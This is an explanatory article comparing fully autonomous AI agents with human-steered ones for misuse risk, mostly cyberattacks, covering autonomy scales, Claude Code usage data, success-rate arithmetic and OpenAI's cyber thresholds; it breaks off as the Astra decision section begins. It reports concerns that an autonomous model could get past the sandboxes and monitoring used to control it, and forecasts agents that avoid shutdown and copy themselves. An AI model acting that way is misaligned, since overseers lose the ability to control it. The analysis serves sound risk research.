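# Fully autonomous AI systems and human-steered workflows: how the difference affects misuse risk

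## What full autonomy and human steering mean

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into a computer network or run a fraud. The system may do little more than answer the attacker's questions. In a human-steered workflow, it may do most of the work while the attacker chooses targets, approves steps and corrects mistakes. A fully autonomous system carries out a long task from goal to result with no human decision or correction on the way. How much the risk differs between the two matters to AI developers, who write autonomy into their safety thresholds, and to people who defend computer networks. Most of the evidence comes from cyberattacks, because researchers can rehearse them on simulated networks and security companies investigate real ones.

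### Models, agents and scaffolds

Such a system is built around a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. A model on its own gives an answer and stops. To make it act, developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is code that gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, keeps a memory of what has happened so far, and passes it from one step to the next. A model set up this way to take actions over many steps is an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it takes in the task, plans, picks an action, carries it out, reads the result, and evaluates what it has before repeating the process.

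The scaffold can greatly affect how well a system performs. One research system in the survey, HPTSA, has a planning agent that creates specialist agents for different kinds of software flaw. Without that coordination, its success rate on a single attempt fell by a factor of thirteen.

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI's definition stresses independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, opens by equating "agentic" with "autonomous". This loses a useful distinction, because an agent that waits for a person's approval before every command is still an agent but has little autonomy.

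### The stages of an intrusion

In a network intrusion, the attacker typically learns what machines and software the target exposes, exploits a weakness to get inside, moves from the first machine to others while gaining wider permissions, and copies out valuable data. Some attackers lock or destroy the data instead. Later steps depend on what earlier ones reveal, so nobody can plan the whole intrusion in advance, and a person or an AI system has to keep choosing what to do next. In a human-steered intrusion, a person makes at least some of those choices.

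A system's degree of autonomy does not settle who is to blame for the harm. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by the legal blog Inside Privacy, separates malicious use, where someone intends the harm, from malfunctions, where a system fails or operates outside its intended limits. It also has a category for broad effects on society. An attacker who uses an agent to attack a hospital's network is misusing it, whether the attacker approves each step or leaves it to run unattended. If a company's own agent wipes a customer database during routine cleanup, that is a malfunction. The word "autonomous" can blur this distinction because it suggests a machine with aims of its own. In misuse the aim is a person's, however little that person does afterwards. Some cases involve both, such as when an attacker's agent damages systems the attacker meant to leave alone.

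### One audit, three arrangements

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) explains its scale of autonomy by keeping the model, the tools and the request the same and changing only what the user does. Its example is a research report on the economics of generative AI. The same method works for a security task. Suppose a company wants its website's administrator to check the site for weaknesses.

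The administrator asks the chatbot what to look for and gets a list. She runs the checks herself, pastes the results back, and asks what they mean. The chatbot may flag one warning as serious, but she decides whether to follow it up, and she types every command. If a check fails, she works out why, perhaps after asking the chatbot again.

If she uses an agent that needs approval, she gives it the site's address and access to some tools. It drafts a plan, surveys the site, and reports that one form looks vulnerable. Confirming this would mean testing the flaw on the live site, which could disrupt it, so the agent stops and waits. She tells it to use a test copy instead. When it later reports that the website shares a server with the payroll system and asks whether to look there too, she says no.

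When the agent works alone, she gives it the same goal and a description of what is in bounds, then reads its report the next morning. By then the agent has decided for itself whether to try the flaw on the live site and, if her instructions didn't mention payroll, whether payroll was in bounds. If a test crashed the website at two in the morning, the agent fixed it, worked around it, or carried on without noticing.

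All three cases could use the same model. They differ on separate questions that the word "autonomous" covers.

| Question | Chatbot advice | Agent with approvals | Agent left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Administrator | Administrator | Administrator |
| Who picks the targets? | Administrator | Agent proposes, administrator chooses | Agent, within the bounds set at the start |
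| Who executes the steps? | Administrator | Agent | Agent |
| Who approves escalation to riskier steps? | Administrator | Administrator | Nobody, after the first instruction |
| Who recovers from errors? | Administrator, with advice | Either | Agent |

The person always sets the goal but can hand over the other parts of the work separately. For example, an attacker might leave execution and error recovery to the agent but choose the victims personally, or let the agent choose the victims but require approval before the theft.

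For this reason, several recent papers do not rate autonomy with a single number. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) names at least five dimensions of autonomy: how long the task runs, how many kinds of action are available, how open the environment is, how much authority the system holds, and whether it can create further agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) assigns a level to each class of action, so the supervised agent in the audit could have full autonomy to survey pages but need approval for every live test. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) does keep one level for the whole system, set by the strongest action the system takes without a new human decision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that a person's approval does not make an action reversible, a caution that applies to all of these schemes.

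### Measures that disagree

People usually measure autonomy by the share of the work the system does, the number of decision points (moments when it waits for a person), or the time it runs unattended. Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows that these measures can give conflicting results for the same system.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four user messages, each followed by around ten agent actions, so the agent took about nine in ten steps. Yet people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and only 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). People therefore mostly chose the direction, even though the agent carried out most of the steps.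 The decision percentages are rough because a model estimated them from the transcripts, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. A share-of-work figure, such as the 80 to 90 percent that Anthropic gave for an espionage campaign it detected in 2025, therefore does not show who made the important choices.

Another measure of autonomy is how long an agent works unattended. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Readers often compare these figures with those of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. METR's figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, and a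 fast agent might finish them in a fraction of that time.

The same study also shows that an agent with no approval step can still have an attentive person supervising it, which a count of decision points can miss. New users approved every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had stopped approving each step and instead watched and stepped in. Most of these users were writing ordinary software, so the figures don't show how attackers behave.

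Some approvals also matter more than others. Feng and colleagues make this point in criticizing developers' safety frameworks that focus on what a model can achieve alone. They argue that an agent that can earn money unaided poses about the same risk as one that can do so once a user clicks "approve", although only the first would count as fully autonomous. They also worry about rubber-stamping, where a bored user approves whatever appears. In a human-steered attack, the person giving approval is the attacker, not the check on the machine that most writing on human oversight describes. The approval step then protects no one, but it still matters for misuse because it requires the attacker to be present and to know enough to choose well.

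### The published scales

Graded scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines through the levels of driving automation that car makers and regulators use. The scales for AI also have numbered levels with full autonomy at the top, but they grade different things.

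Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, published the best-known scale for hacking tools in June 2025. Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, starts from a distinction that robotics takes for granted. Automation is the execution of predefined tasks without human intervention, and autonomy requires a system to adapt to situations its designers never programmed. A classic computer worm spreads with nobody at the keyboard, but its author wrote every move beforehand, so it is automated and not autonomous. (*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) gets at something similar by grading agents on two things at once, shrinking input from the user and shrinking code from the developer.)

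At Level 0, the lowest of the six levels, a professional works with no tools, which Mayoral-Vilches calls virtually impossible. At Level 1, conventional tools carry out commands and people make every decision. At Level 2, a language model helps to plan and a person carries out the plan. Level 3 systems can scan and exploit on their own in well-defined scenarios but need a person for edge cases and validation. Level 4 systems are meant to cover the whole security assessment, including fixes, with minimal intervention. A Level 5 system would handle all cybersecurity tasks in all conditions without human involvement. In June 2025, Mayoral-Vilches judged that no such system existed and that one might never be practical.

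A system does not qualify for the top level if a person could veto its result at any point, even in a later review. The test case is XBOW, a company whose AI system topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws to companies. XBOW advertised the system as fully autonomous, but its staff reviewed the findings before submission to comply with the platform's policy on automated tools. Mayoral-Vilches is right that this puts a person in the loop for the task of filing good reports. The review is less clearly part of the task of finding flaws, because it came after the system had found them, and an attacker has no platform policy to satisfy. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, an open-source competitor to XBOW's product. The paper places CAI at Level 4.

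In this scale's table, Level 4 differs from Level 3 by including mitigation, meaning the repair of the weaknesses found. Attackers have no interest in repairs, so a purely offensive agent could break in and steal data with no human help and still be rated Level 3, "semi-automated". Even the scale's own author uses it loosely. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) regroups the levels into the overlapping categories of automation (0 to 2), augmentation (2 to 4) and agency (4 to 5). It lists CAI under agency as an "autonomous system", four months after the earlier paper had called it semi-autonomous in practice.

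*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) gives a more general scale, based on the role the AI plays beside a person. Level 0 involves no AI. At Level 1 the AI is a tool that handles minor sub-tasks, and at Level 2 it is a consultant that takes on a substantive part of the work when a person calls on it. At Level 3 it is an equal collaborator, at Level 4 an expert that drives the work while a person gives guidance, and at Level 5 a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability makes the higher levels possible but doesn't force anyone to use them. For example, a company with a very strong model can still run it as a consultant.

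The two scales disagree about the highest level of autonomy. Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous system to know when to consult humans, but for Mayoral-Vilches a system that depends on such consultation is not fully autonomous. Feng and colleagues are closer to Mayoral-Vilches. At their highest level, the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Their labels are easy to confuse with those of Morris and colleagues because they name the user's role rather than the AI's. A "consultant" is an AI that gives advice in the older Morris scale, but a person whom the agent asks for advice in the newer Feng scale. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's scheme, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, classifies only single actions. With a human in the loop, the system acts after approval; with a human on the loop, it acts unless someone stops it;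 with the human out of the loop, it acts without either check.

| Scale | What it grades | Top level | What is left for a person at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 5, agent | Answering when the system consults them |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 5, observer | Reading logs, pressing an off-switch |
| Mayoral-Vilches | Security tasks the system handles by itself | 5, autonomous | Nothing, in any conditions |
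| Shahriar and colleagues | Authority the system holds by design | 3, end to end | Minimal intervention or none |

### What researchers have built

Shahriar and colleagues first posted their survey in October 2025 and have since extended it to papers from 2026. They devised a four-level scale and used it to classify attack and defence systems from the research literature. Level 0 systems only recommend, Level 1 systems assist a human operator, and Level 2 systems run parts of a workflow but need approval at critical points. Level 3 systems plan, reason and execute from end to end with little or no human intervention.

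Of the 47 offensive systems, 39 were at Level 3, five at Level 2, three at Level 1 and none at Level 0. Of the 35 defensive systems, five were at Level 3, ten at Level 2, fifteen at Level 1 and five at Level 0. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference more to design choices than to ability. A defensive agent that wrongly cuts a machine off from the network can halt a business, so its designers keep a person in charge, while offensive research systems often run in sealed test environments where a mistake does little harm.

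The levels behind the figure of 39 record how much authority designers gave a system, not how often it succeeds. The systems are research prototypes, not tools recovered from criminals, and "minimal" intervention can still include some human involvement. Other researchers would have classified some of the same systems differently. VulnBot, a team of specialist agents for testing networks, is at Level 3 on both this scale and that of Mayoral-Vilches. Level 3 is the highest level on this scale, but on Mayoral-Vilches's it means semi-automated, with a person on hand for the unexpected. The two sources also disagree about PentestGPT, an early AI assistant for security testers. Shahriar and colleagues cite it as an example of the move towards fully autonomous execution, while Mayoral-Vilches describes it as a planning aid whose user must carry out every action.

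The term "end to end" also needs care, because the end is often an early stage of an intrusion. When Shahriar and colleagues mapped the literature onto the stages of an intrusion, they counted 52 papers on discovering vulnerabilities and 50 on exploiting them. Only 13 dealt with what follows entry, such as spreading to other machines, two with keeping a foothold, and three with getting data out. They suggest this is partly because of ethical caution about building autonomous malware and partly because models have had difficulty staying stealthy and keeping track of a situation over long periods. Since only three papers in the survey reached data theft, most of the 39 Level 3 systems must be completing something much shorter than a full intrusion, such as finding a flaw or getting into a single machine.

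## Why removing the human operator could change the risk

An attacker whose agent already carries out most of the steps can keep supervising it or leave it to run. Researchers and officials give five main reasons to think that leaving it to run would raise the risk. Skilled labour would no longer limit the number of attacks, attacks would move faster than people can respond, attackers would need less skill, nobody would be there to hesitate or stop the attack, and it would be harder to trace an attack and hold someone responsible. Comparing an autonomous agent with a person who steers the same agent is more useful than comparing it with a hacker who has no AI, as these arguments often do, because the person steering the agent already gets much of the benefit of its speed and skill.

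### Labour and the number of attacks

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, full automation would remove the bottleneck of human involvement and could let attackers operate at much greater scale. People are a bottleneck in conventional hacking because anyone who wants to run more operations has to find, pay and trust more skilled people. RAND, a US research institute, grades operations by the resources behind them. An amateur works alone for several days with up to $1,000, a crime syndicate can put ten people and $1 million into one operation, and the most capable states can put in 1,000 people and $1 billion. According to The Cipher Brief, the security researcher Sean Heelan thinks a capable state's supply of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) already depends on how much model use it can afford, and no longer on how many skilled hackers it can recruit.

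But a person who steers agents also saves a lot of labour. Suppose one run of an attack takes 150 minutes of machine time and 6 minutes of the attacker's attention, which are round figures based on published timings from recorded misuse. Each run lasts 156 minutes in total, so one person can interleave 156 ÷ 6 = 26 runs and complete ten an hour, or 80 in an eight-hour day. A real operator would manage fewer, because several agents would sometimes need attention at once and because remembering the state of each of 26 unfinished intrusions takes time.

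If the runs need no attention, the limits become computing power and targets. With enough computing power for 26 runs at a time, agents working around the clock would finish about 250 a day. That is three times the supervised figure, but nearly all of the gain comes from working through the night, which a gang could also do with three shifts of operators. The difference grows when the attacker wants to expand, because doubling the computing power doubles the number of unattended runs, whereas a supervised operation would also have to double its staff. Eventually vulnerable targets run short, and more computing power no longer helps.

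### What a person's corrections are worth

The number of runs matters only if some of them succeed. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed typical failures of agents in long attacks: they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and could not recover from simple errors without a person's help. Models have improved since, and tests now measure their reliability directly. Even small error rates matter, as a simple calculation shows.

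Suppose an intrusion has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time. The whole intrusion then succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a person reviews the work and repairs half of the failures, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the intrusion succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Removing the person therefore pays only if it roughly triples the number of runs. The break-even point depends heavily on how reliable the agent is:

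| Reliability of each step | Success over 20 steps, agent alone | Success with half the failures repaired | Increase in runs needed to replace the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 12% | 10.5 times |
| 90% | 12% | 36% | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 1.7 times |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 1.1 times |

An attacker would be foolish not to supervise an agent that is 80% reliable. Once reliability reaches 99%, supervision adds so little that almost any increase in volume justifies letting the agent run alone. A modest improvement in the model can therefore lead an attacker to stop supervising it, even if the model gains no new kind of ability.

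The calculation favours autonomy in opportunistic attacks, where the attacker will take any vulnerable system. At 90% reliability, 1,000 supervised runs would produce about 360 break-ins and 3,000 unattended runs about 365. An attacker who moved from 80 supervised runs a day to 250 unattended ones would therefore break into roughly as many systems, and with any more computing power would break into more.

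Human steering is the better choice against one hard target, such as a particular defence ministry, because the attacker can't make up for a low success rate by moving on to other victims. Repeated attempts on the same network are rarely independent. A defence that stopped the agent once will probably stop it again, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders or use up a valuable zero-day, a flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about. Three unattended attempts would therefore usually fall short of the 32% chance of success they would have if each had an independent 12% chance, and even 32% is slightly below the supervised 36%. Mayoral-Vilches, advising security professionals, expects the best results in the near future from experts who steer the overall effort while machines do the rote work, an approach that also suits spies.

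Both calculations rest on assumptions that won't hold in real attacks. The reliability calculation assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. In practice errors cluster, because an agent that misreads a network early on will probably make bad choices afterwards. But an agent that notices a failure and tries another approach loses only time, so its success rate can be higher than 12%. The comparison also assumes that targets are similar, but an attacker who triples the number of runs will probably have to include systems that are better defended or less valuable.

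The share of failures a person repairs also depends on their skill. An expert might repair more than half. A novice who repairs one in ten would raise the success rate only from 12% to 15%, so unskilled attackers lose the least by letting the agent run unattended.

### Speed

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay by Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier published on Schneier on Security, makes a strong version of the speed argument. It argues that defenders can no longer count on having time to install a fix after a flaw becomes known, because agents find and exploit flaws at computer speed. Adkins, Evron and Schneier call their projections speculation.

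Attackers who supervise their agents can still get most of this speed. In the example above, the person's 6 minutes add only 4% to a run of 150 minutes, if the person is at the keyboard. Removing the person saves much more time when an agent would otherwise stop at two in the morning and wait until nine. It also helps when one operator supervises so many agents that they have to queue for attention. Avoiding these delays would help an attacker racing to exploit a new flaw before a fix spreads a lot, but would make very little difference to a spy who plans to stay in a network for a year.

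The available timings don't show how much faster autonomy itself makes attacks. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reported a Google finding that attackers with AI agents had stolen login details in under six hours. That is fast, but it leaves plenty of time for a person to approve steps. Conventional intrusions can also be fast. According to security companies, intruders take an average of about 48 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, and about three days to copy out data, so defenders who take a week to react are already too late to stop many attackers who don't use AI.

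Speed can also make an attack easier to detect. In November 2026, Google's analysts found that autonomous attack tools gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). An opportunistic attacker can accept being noticed by some victims if others respond too late, but against a well-defended network, detection may end the operation.

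### Skill

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that people now need far less skill to use or build offensive tools. Security professionals traditionally trained for a long time and learned the profession's ethics along the way. Someone who instructs an agent without that training misses the ethical education and lacks the knowledge to judge whether the agent's output does what it should. Happe and colleagues call the result a capability-ethics gap.

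A chatbot that explains each step lowers the skill an attacker needs, and a fully autonomous agent lowers it further by making the decisions at which a beginner would get stuck, so the attacker only has to supply a goal. In a human-steered attack, someone has to tell promising leads from dead ends, and an attacker who can't do this wastes much of the agent's capability.

Beginners don't necessarily gain the most from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates yearly losses in a range of attack scenarios, with and without AI. In its models, current AI raised expected losses in nearly every scenario, and most of all in phishing (deceptive messages) by amateurs. Beyond that case, there was no clear link between an attacker's capability and the uplift, the extra harm that AI makes possible. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from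 the judgement of human experts and from language models standing in for experts.

An autonomous intrusion may also be only part of a crime. Security Affairs' *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons* comments on the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It lists work that attackers still had to do themselves, including analysing complex targets, managing infrastructure and coordinating the operation. Later agents have taken over more of the technical work, but a beginner with a stolen database still has to find a buyer and collect the money without getting caught.

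### Nobody to hesitate or stop

When an operation needs ten people, any of them can refuse, quit, or report it to the police. This is a safeguard against large crimes, and AI weakens it. But one committed criminal steering 26 agents already operates without the other nine people. Full autonomy removes only the last person, who is assumed to want the attack. That is why Happe and colleagues call a human in the loop a safety measure, which helps well-meaning operators prevent accidents, rather than a security measure.

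The last human operator still matters in some cases, because attackers can change their minds or discover that the machine they are about to lock belongs to a hospital. They also have selfish reasons to want to be able to stop an attack. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia created in 2017, spread far beyond its intended victims and hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. People had planned that operation, so human involvement at the start does not guarantee restraint, but an operator who could have watched the program spread and stopped it might have limited the damage.

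States could also remove the last human operator deliberately. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that would retaliate even if an enemy had killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. They think this would appeal especially to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. The system would have to be autonomous, because one that waits for approval can't deter an enemy who plans to kill the people who would give it. But that autonomy would also prevent anyone from stopping a retaliation launched by mistake. Dubber and Lazar offer this as a possible motive and do not report that any state has built such a system.

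### Responsibility and tracing

Moral responsibility and practical tracing are separate problems. Dubber and Lazar cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument about autonomous weapons, which holds that nobody is responsible for what a machine does if no person can justly answer for it and the machine is not a moral agent. Happe and colleagues see a similar difficulty with hacking agents, whose behaviour depends on the user, the company that made the model, and whoever built the scaffold around it. Even if a toolmaker adds careful safeguards, a user may swap in a stronger model that gets past them.

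One simple argument, by analogy with the law on people who act through others, is that whoever delegates a task remains responsible for its foreseeable consequences. This works well for misuse, where the aim is always a person's. In difficult cases, such as when an agent attacks a system its user never had in mind, the question is more how guilty the user is than whether anyone is guilty.

Removing the human operator could make an attack harder to trace, according to a March 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Operators risk exposing themselves each time they step in to repair or redirect an attack, so an agent that needs no help gives investigators fewer chances to find them. The think tank also suggests that agents could imitate another group's language and working hours, though it calls this speculative.

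An unattended agent can leave evidence of its own, such as the noisy traces Google reported. If it uses a commercial model, its requests also pass through the company that runs the model. An attacker can avoid this by running a model privately, but large models need expensive hardware that somebody has to buy, rent or steal. Autonomy may therefore make the operator harder to identify but the attack easier to notice. Which effect matters more will depend largely on how defenders look for attacks.

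### The forecast of highly autonomous agents

The think tank's report is mainly a forecast of "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which it defines as systems that can carry out multi-stage attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. They would also have to maintain their own computing infrastructure, coordinate copies of themselves, obtain money and avoid shutdown. At a minimum, such a system would match ten experienced hackers working on an operation for several months with a budget of up to $1 million, which is the level RAND assigns to crime syndicates.

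The forecast's definition requires much more than full autonomy. An agent that broke into one badly protected company overnight and stole its data without human help would be fully autonomous for that task but would fall far short of the definition.

The forecast relies on time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. The forecasters chose a month of work, about 192 hours, as a rough target and calculated how many doublings it would take to reach it. In software engineering, METR had measured a time horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in December 2025, and had found a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the remaining 4.9 doublings would be complete in late 2028. In hacking, the UK AI Security Institute had measured 1 hour 20 minutes, with a doubling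 time of about eight months. The target is 7.2 doublings away, which puts the forecast date in the second quarter of 2030.

The forecasters call this a naive extrapolation and a suggestive sketch. It assumes that the trends continue and that the test tasks resemble the work of a real campaign. The tests omit some necessary abilities, such as staying hidden for months while defenders adapt, and a complete system won't be possible until the slowest-developing ability is ready. A campaign may also require more than a month of expert work. If it required six months, the dates would move to between 2030 and early 2032.

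The 50% success rate is another weak point. Some steps in an intrusion allow only one attempt, and at an 80% success rate GPT-5.2's time horizon fell to 55 minutes. Starting from that figure with the same doubling time would move the software date from late 2028 to about the middle of 2030. For attacks that are easy to retry, the correction would move the date earlier, because the attacker needs only occasional success. The starting figures are also dated. They come from models released in 2025, and Happe and colleagues describe models with advanced hacking abilities that appeared in April 2026, a month after the forecast.

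According to the forecast, states might want such agents to make up for a shortage of hackers. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine, for example, had limited military effect partly because Russia had too few hackers to sustain them through a long war. But the forecasters think the United States and China, which are the most likely to build such agents first, might prefer separate tools for particular tasks because these are more predictable and easier to control. This fits the reliability calculation, in which attackers with the hardest targets have the most reason to keep a person involved. If they do prefer separate tools, these states could be able to build a fully autonomous attacker some time before they choose to use one.

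### Full autonomy as an alarm

If skilled people working with AI already cause most of the harm, full autonomy is a poor warning sign, because it would appear only after the risk had become serious. Recent descriptions of attacks give this argument some support. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said in November 2026 that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, but with much greater speed and scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly said that month that he expected the danger to come from long-tolerated flaws that attackers can now find and exploit at scale, not from new methods of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

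Three weeks later the centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, it added that the tools the agents used gave typical attackers no new capability. If the harm comes from doing familiar things faster and more often, it can grow a great deal while people are still approving steps, though none of these officials was discussing whether autonomy is a good warning sign.

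There is less evidence that human-steered attacks cause *most* of the harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous comment puts the damage from cyberattacks that involve AI at far more than $20 billion a year. The comment doesn't separate damage caused by AI from damage that would have happened anyway, or supervised attacks from unattended ones.

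The labour calculation supports the argument without that figure. A hacker who did each run by hand in the same 156 minutes could handle one at a time. If each run needed only 6 minutes of the hacker's work, the hacker could handle 26. A warning triggered only when human work reached zero would miss this entire increase.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests that a good threshold is clear, based on evidence, workable in practice, and set at the point where tolerable risk becomes intolerable. Full autonomy is an unclear threshold because published scales define it differently. The arithmetic also doesn't show that risk becomes intolerable when human attention falls to zero minutes. The amount of human attention behind each successful attack would give earlier warning, though defenders can rarely observe it.

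Full autonomy is still worth watching for because it would remove a limit on how far an attacker can expand. As long as each run needs some human attention, an attacker who wants to grow must eventually recruit people, who cost money and might reveal the operation. Full autonomy is therefore a reasonable warning sign for very large opportunistic campaigns, but a poor one for the damage that a few skilled people can do with good agents.

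### Where people must do physical work

Whether a human steers the system matters less outside computing. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) attributes AI's natural fit with hacking to the domain being entirely digital. An agent can act in it directly, and developers can generate training data through experiments or by having systems practise against themselves. Dubber and Lazar argue that an armed autonomous vehicle that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while software can copy itself and keep operating.

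Making a biological weapon requires a laboratory and people to work in it. Happe and colleagues point out that such a laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas starting to use an off-the-shelf language model costs very little. An AI system that planned the project without supervision would still be limited by its dependence on people to handle the materials, any of whom could make a mistake, refuse to continue or go to the police.

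## How developers' safety frameworks use autonomy to set thresholds

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to adding safeguards or pausing work once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. A company can define a cyberattack threshold by what a model does alone or by how much the model adds to the harm people can do, and the definition affects whether a human-steered attack counts. OpenAI uses autonomy to define its highest cyber threshold. Google started with one threshold of each kind and now has only one, based on added harm.

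### OpenAI's first version

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, sorted models' cyber abilities into four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A Medium model made human operators much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. A High model with tools could find and demonstrate valuable exploits against hardened (well-defended) targets "without human intervention", or could carry out a whole operation without human intervention once given a detailed strategy. A Critical model could produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems unaided, or could devise and carry out a new kind of attack "given only a high level desired goal".

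The lowest level covered help for a person, and the highest covered full autonomy. Both High and Critical required the model to work unaided once it had started, but only Critical required it to make its own plan rather than follow someone else's.

### The 2025 revision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the High and Critical thresholds. The Critical wording for cyber is almost the same as in 2023, but OpenAI rewrote High. A model now reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

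The High threshold no longer contains the phrase "without human intervention". OpenAI also introduces the two kinds of automation with the word "including", which suggests that other ways of removing a bottleneck would count too. On that reading, a model that let one criminal supervise dozens of intrusions could meet the threshold even if it regularly needed the criminal's help. OpenAI does not say this explicitly, and a stricter reader could take "automating end-to-end" to exclude any help.

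The revision also split the 2023 framework's Model Autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category with its own High and Critical levels. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. It said its threat models for these two, meaning its accounts of how they would lead to harm, were not yet mature enough.

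OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". The definition includes tricking people where the attack requires it. This is very close to what researchers call full autonomy, but it does not by itself put a model over any threshold. If a model with long-range autonomy is also High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

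OpenAI considers autonomy in hacking partly because of misalignment. In its framework, OpenAI warns that a model with both long-range autonomy and strong cyber abilities might get past the sandboxes and monitoring used to control it, which would make every other risk harder to track. This danger comes from the model itself, even if no criminal has access to it, so a threshold based on whether the model can work alone fits it well. The threshold fits misuse less well because a criminal can provide whatever help the model needs.

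*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is a critique that compares the two versions. It praises the new structure but expresses moderate worry about "the thresholds, especially for cyber". According to the critique, the cyber thresholds matter so much partly because no other category triggers safeguards against misalignment.

### What a tester would have to show

In the Critical threshold, "without human intervention" restricts what people may do after the test begins. Testers can build the scaffold and supply the tools beforehand, since the threshold is for a "tool-augmented model". Once the test starts, they can't give the agent hints or help it when it gets stuck. Some cases are still unclear. For example, if an expert runs the agent twenty times and keeps the best result, nobody has intervened in any run, but the expert has done some of the work by choosing.

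This condition covers only finding flaws and developing exploits for them. A model could meet it without breaking into a real organisation, and an attacker using its exploits might still choose the victim, plan the intrusion and steal the data themselves. The first route to Critical therefore measures autonomy in one part of an attack that a person may be steering.

Under OpenAI's second condition, the agent is "given only a high level desired goal", so supplying a network map, a list of likely weaknesses or an outline plan would invalidate the test. The agent also has to complete an attack against a hardened target using a new strategy. Testing this requires a realistically defended network and experts who can judge novelty. The condition does not repeat "without human intervention", but "end-to-end" implies that an agent that meets it could carry out a whole attack with full autonomy.

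Neither condition includes a success rate or a cost. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred expensive attempts technically can carry out the attack, but it would be much less useful to most criminals than one that succeeds half the time with occasional help. A low success rate in a test is also only weak reassurance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it meets legal requirements, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better scaffolds may improve its performance.

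### The Astra decision

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. In December 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company was already planning as though each new model could reach High. It linked the rising risk particularly to models' ability to work alone for longer, which makes brute-force attacks easier. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

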